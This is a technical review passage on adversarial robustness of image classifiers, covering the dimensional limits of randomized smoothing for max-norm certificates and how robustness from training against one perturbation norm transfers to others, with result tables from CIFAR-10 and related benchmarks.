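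Smoothing still works well for small budgets on small images. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) used noise with σ = 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and divided the certified Euclidean radius by √d. They certified 62.6% of test images at a max-norm of 2/255, compared with 54.0% for the best non-smoothing method they listed. At this noise level, 100,000 noisy copies can certify a max-norm radius of at most 2.1/255.

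### Why other noise does not help

Blum and colleagues prove that the noise needed to certify max-norm robustness by smoothing grows with the size of the image, whatever the noise distribution. A smoothing certificate has to hold for every original classifier, including one designed to detect whether the noise has shifted, so the noise must look almost the same before and after any allowed perturbation. In an image with d pixel values, a max-norm budget of ε allows every value to change by +ε or −ε, which gives a perturbation of Euclidean length ε√d. More than d/2 of these perturbations can be mutually perpendicular, like the rows of a Hadamard matrix. To make shifts this long hard to detect in all these directions, the noise needs a variance that grows in proportion to ε²d at 99% of the pixel values.

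The theorem shows how the required noise grows with the dimension d, but not exactly how much noise is needed. For a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and a gap of 0.5 between the probabilities of the top two labels, the bound requires a root-mean-square noise of only 0.09 per pixel value, whereas Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 2.6. When Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 48 by 48 and 64 by 64 pixels and raised σ in proportion to √d, the curves of certified accuracy against max-norm radius stayed similar.

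Yang and colleagues prove a limit, for any norm, on the radius that randomized smoothing can certify, provided that smoothing leaves images distinguishable if they differ by at least 1 in that norm. The limit depends on the norm's cotype-2 constant, which is large if many perturbations of size 1, added with random signs, can have a small sum. Under the max-norm, d perturbations that each change a different pixel value by 1 add up to a perturbation of size 1 whatever their signs, so the constant is at least √d and the certified radius is at most of order 1/√d. The limit holds even if the noise distribution varies from image to image. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds the same dependence on d for noise that is independent at each pixel.

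The theorem also implies that, up to a constant, no noise does better than Gaussian noise for spectral budgets. On a square channel with P rows, the sum of P perturbations that each change a different diagonal pixel by 1 always has a spectral norm of 1. By the theorem, the certified spectral radius is therefore at most of order 1/√P, or 1/√(3P) for a colour image in block form. Converting a Euclidean certificate gives the same factors.

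The shape of the noise does matter when the budget limits the L1 norm, the sum of absolute changes. Yang and colleagues certified 46% of ImageNet images at an L1 radius of 1.5 with uniform noise, compared with 31% for the Laplace noise used in earlier work.

To get around the barrier, Yang and colleagues suggest that a certificate use more information about the original classifier than the probability of its top label, but they note that one such method is 100 times slower. Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the number of dimensions first, and *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths images in a low-dimensional projection. A projection may let the classifier tolerate more noise, but if it preserves overall brightness, the √d remains in the conversion because a uniform shift of ε still has length ε√d after the projection.

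*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound on the Euclidean radius with a factor of 5/√d and concludes that this radius also shrinks as images grow. But the bound multiplies that factor by the radius of a ball that contains most of the noise, which is about σ√d for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ. The bound therefore stays near 5σ at every image size. The Euclidean radius shrinks only if larger images require less noise per pixel.

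The limits proved in 2020 apply to any smoothing certificate based only on label probabilities, so max-norm certificates for large photographs need another method or more information about the classifier.

### Training against one norm and testing on another

Most defended networks have no certificate, so researchers can only test whether their robustness carries over. Roth and colleagues give a reason to expect problems. They study adversarial training with an Lp budget and a loss that measures how far the network's outputs move. They prove that this training penalises the largest output change, per unit of Lp perturbation, that the network can produce near a training image. This maximum depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation.

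Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that robustness in one norm can rule out robustness in another. In their example, the label is +1 or −1. One input value usually equals the label, and d others are noisy, with standard deviation 1 and a mean of only η in the label's direction, where η is of order 1/√d. A classifier can rely on the first value, which no max-norm perturbation below 1 can reverse, but an L1 attacker can concentrate the whole budget on it. The classifier can instead add up the noisy values. Reversing their sum takes an L1 perturbation of order √d, but a max-norm attacker only has to move each value by 2η. They prove that against a max-norm budget of 2η and an L1 budget of 2, no classifier has an error below 50% averaged over the two attacks, the same as always giving one label.

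The conflict between norms also appears in tests on real images from CIFAR-10, though it is less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh used a max-norm budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 2000/255, or 7.8. A network trained against max-norm attacks labelled 71.0% of images correctly under max-norm attack, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose either norm for each image. A network trained against L1 attacks labelled 53.1% correctly when the attacker had the same choice.

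*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) added the Euclidean norm. The table compares its results with those from *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, for networks trained with the ordinary optimiser SGD. Both papers used an 18-layer residual network. The Euclidean budget is 0.5 and the L1 budget is 12 in every row, while the max-norm budget is 0.03 in the 2019 rows and 8/255 in the 2026 rows. The last column gives the union accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly under all three attacks.

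| Year | Trained against | Unaltered | Max-norm | Euclidean | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Max-norm | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| 2019 | Euclidean | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| 2019 | All three | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| 2026 | Max-norm | 78.6% | 45.8% | 58.2% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 2026 | Euclidean | 87.6% | 25.9% | 65.5% | 25.0% | 20.5% |
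| 2026 | L1 | 84.1% | 17.1% | 59.2% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| 2026 | Max-norm and L1 | 79.2% | 40.8% | 64.9% | 52.2% | 40.4% |

Robustness from max-norm training carries over fairly well to the Euclidean budget but badly to L1. An L1 budget of 12 lets the attacker change 3,060 of the 3,072 values by one brightness step each, or twelve values by the full range. Changing twelve values by the full range has a Euclidean length of 3.5, seven times the Euclidean budget, and concentrates the change in a few values, which max-norm attacks never do.

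How much robustness is lost depends on the network. In the 2026 experiments, a vision transformer trained only against max-norm attacks kept 32.6% accuracy under L1 attack, four times as much as the residual network. But it was weaker than the residual network under max-norm attack, at 31.0%.

Some apparent transfer only reflects weak attacks. Tramèr and Boneh found that their max-norm-trained MNIST network resisted gradient-based Euclidean and L1 attacks but failed against attacks that do not use gradients. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Raising a blank pixel slightly therefore has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in, but a large enough change still affects the output. When Maini and colleagues tested a similar network with both kinds of attack, its accuracy was 90.3% at a max-norm of 0.3, 13.6% at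 a Euclidean length of 2 and 4.2% at an L1 size of 10.

### Training against several norms

The simplest defences against attacks in several norms run a separate attack for each norm and train on either the worst result or all of them. Maini and colleagues combine the norms within one attack, called multi steepest descent (MSD). At every step, MSD computes one candidate per norm, projects each into that norm's allowed set, and continues from the candidate with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, training with MSD gave the 47.0% union accuracy shown in the table, compared with 40.6% for training on all the separate attacks and 34.9% for training on the worst.

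Training one network against both max-norm and L1 attacks makes it less robust than training a separate network for each. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, separate networks reached 71.0% accuracy against max-norm attacks and 66.2% against L1 attacks. If the two goals didn't conflict, a single network could have kept 66.2% against both, but their best jointly trained network kept 61.1%.

One result in the table looks surprising. The 2026 network trained against max-norm and L1 attacks saw no Euclidean attacks in training, yet it withstood them almost as well as the Euclidean-trained network. A linear approximation explains why. Let S be the sum of the absolute entries in the gradient of the correct label's lead, and let T be the largest of them. To withstand both budgets, the lead must exceed (8/255) × S and also 12 × T. The squared Euclidean length of the gradient is at most S × T, so a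 Euclidean perturbation that changes the label must be longer than

√(8/255 × 12) = 0.61,

which is more than the tested 0.5. The inequality Frobenius² ≤ spectral × nuclear gives a similar result for singular values. A nearly linear classifier that withstands a spectral budget a and a nuclear budget b also withstands a Frobenius budget of √(ab).

For a linear classifier, an attacker gains nothing by splitting the budget between two Lp norms. Real networks seem close enough to linear for this result to be useful, since a split attack on Tramèr and Boneh's joint network lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

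Larger networks and other optimisers have not solved the problem. In the 2026 experiments, residual networks with up to 193 million parameters, trained against both max-norm and L1 attacks, reached union accuracies of about 35% to 41%. Monitoring only one norm can also hide a loss of robustness in the other. Between its best checkpoint and the end of training, one of these networks fell from 47.7% to 11.1% in L1 accuracy but only from 40.0% to 37.9% in max-norm accuracy.

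*Robust CurveMoE* (August 2026) sends each image to a mixture of specialised networks. It reports higher union accuracy than MSD: 18.23% against 15.21% on CIFAR-100, and 39.65% against 35.84% on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

Union figures from different papers are often not comparable. *S2O* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results at two sets of max-norm, Euclidean and L1 budgets: (2/255, 0.5, 12) and (8/255, 1.5, 12). Both Euclidean budgets are larger than the linear argument covers, so the Euclidean test is an additional requirement. *Generalist++* (2025) defines union robustness as the average of max-norm and Euclidean accuracy. By that definition, the max-norm-trained network of 2026 would score 52%, although it correctly classifies only 8% of images under all three attacks.

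### Rankings and benchmarks

The ranking of the four networks from 2026 changes from column to column. The network trained against max-norm attacks ranks first under max-norm attack but last under L1 attack and under the union of attacks. A ranking of defences therefore holds only for the stated norm and perturbation budget.

Three linear classifiers for an 8 by 8 grey image show how this happens. The first gives one pixel a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. The second gives all 64 pixels a weight of 1/8, and the third uses weights of +1/8 and −1/8 in a Hadamard pattern. If each has a lead of 0.5 on some image, and we ignore the limits on pixel values, the size of the smallest perturbation that removes the lead is 0.5 divided by the dual norm of the weights. The table gives these sizes.

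| Weights | Max-norm | Euclidean | L1 | Spectral | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uniform | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hadamard | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.18 | 1.41 |

All three are equally robust in a Euclidean test. The first differs from the other two in max-norm and L1 tests, being more robust in one and less robust in the other. No Lp norm distinguishes the uniform weights from the Hadamard weights. Only the spectral and nuclear norms do, and they give opposite rankings.

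Published rankings rely mainly on the max-norm, which makes defences look more robust than they are. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench under several norms. Their worst-case accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points below their max-norm accuracy, and the networks trained against max-norm attacks were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

RobustBench, VanillaBench and *Adversarial Frontiers* do not rank defences by a spectral or nuclear budget. Kazemi and colleagues ran nuclear-norm attacks on trained and smoothed networks, but in separate experiments. A defence that led all these rankings would have a guarantee in the spectral or nuclear norm only if its robustness had been proven, and that guarantee would be limited to what the inequalities between norms imply.
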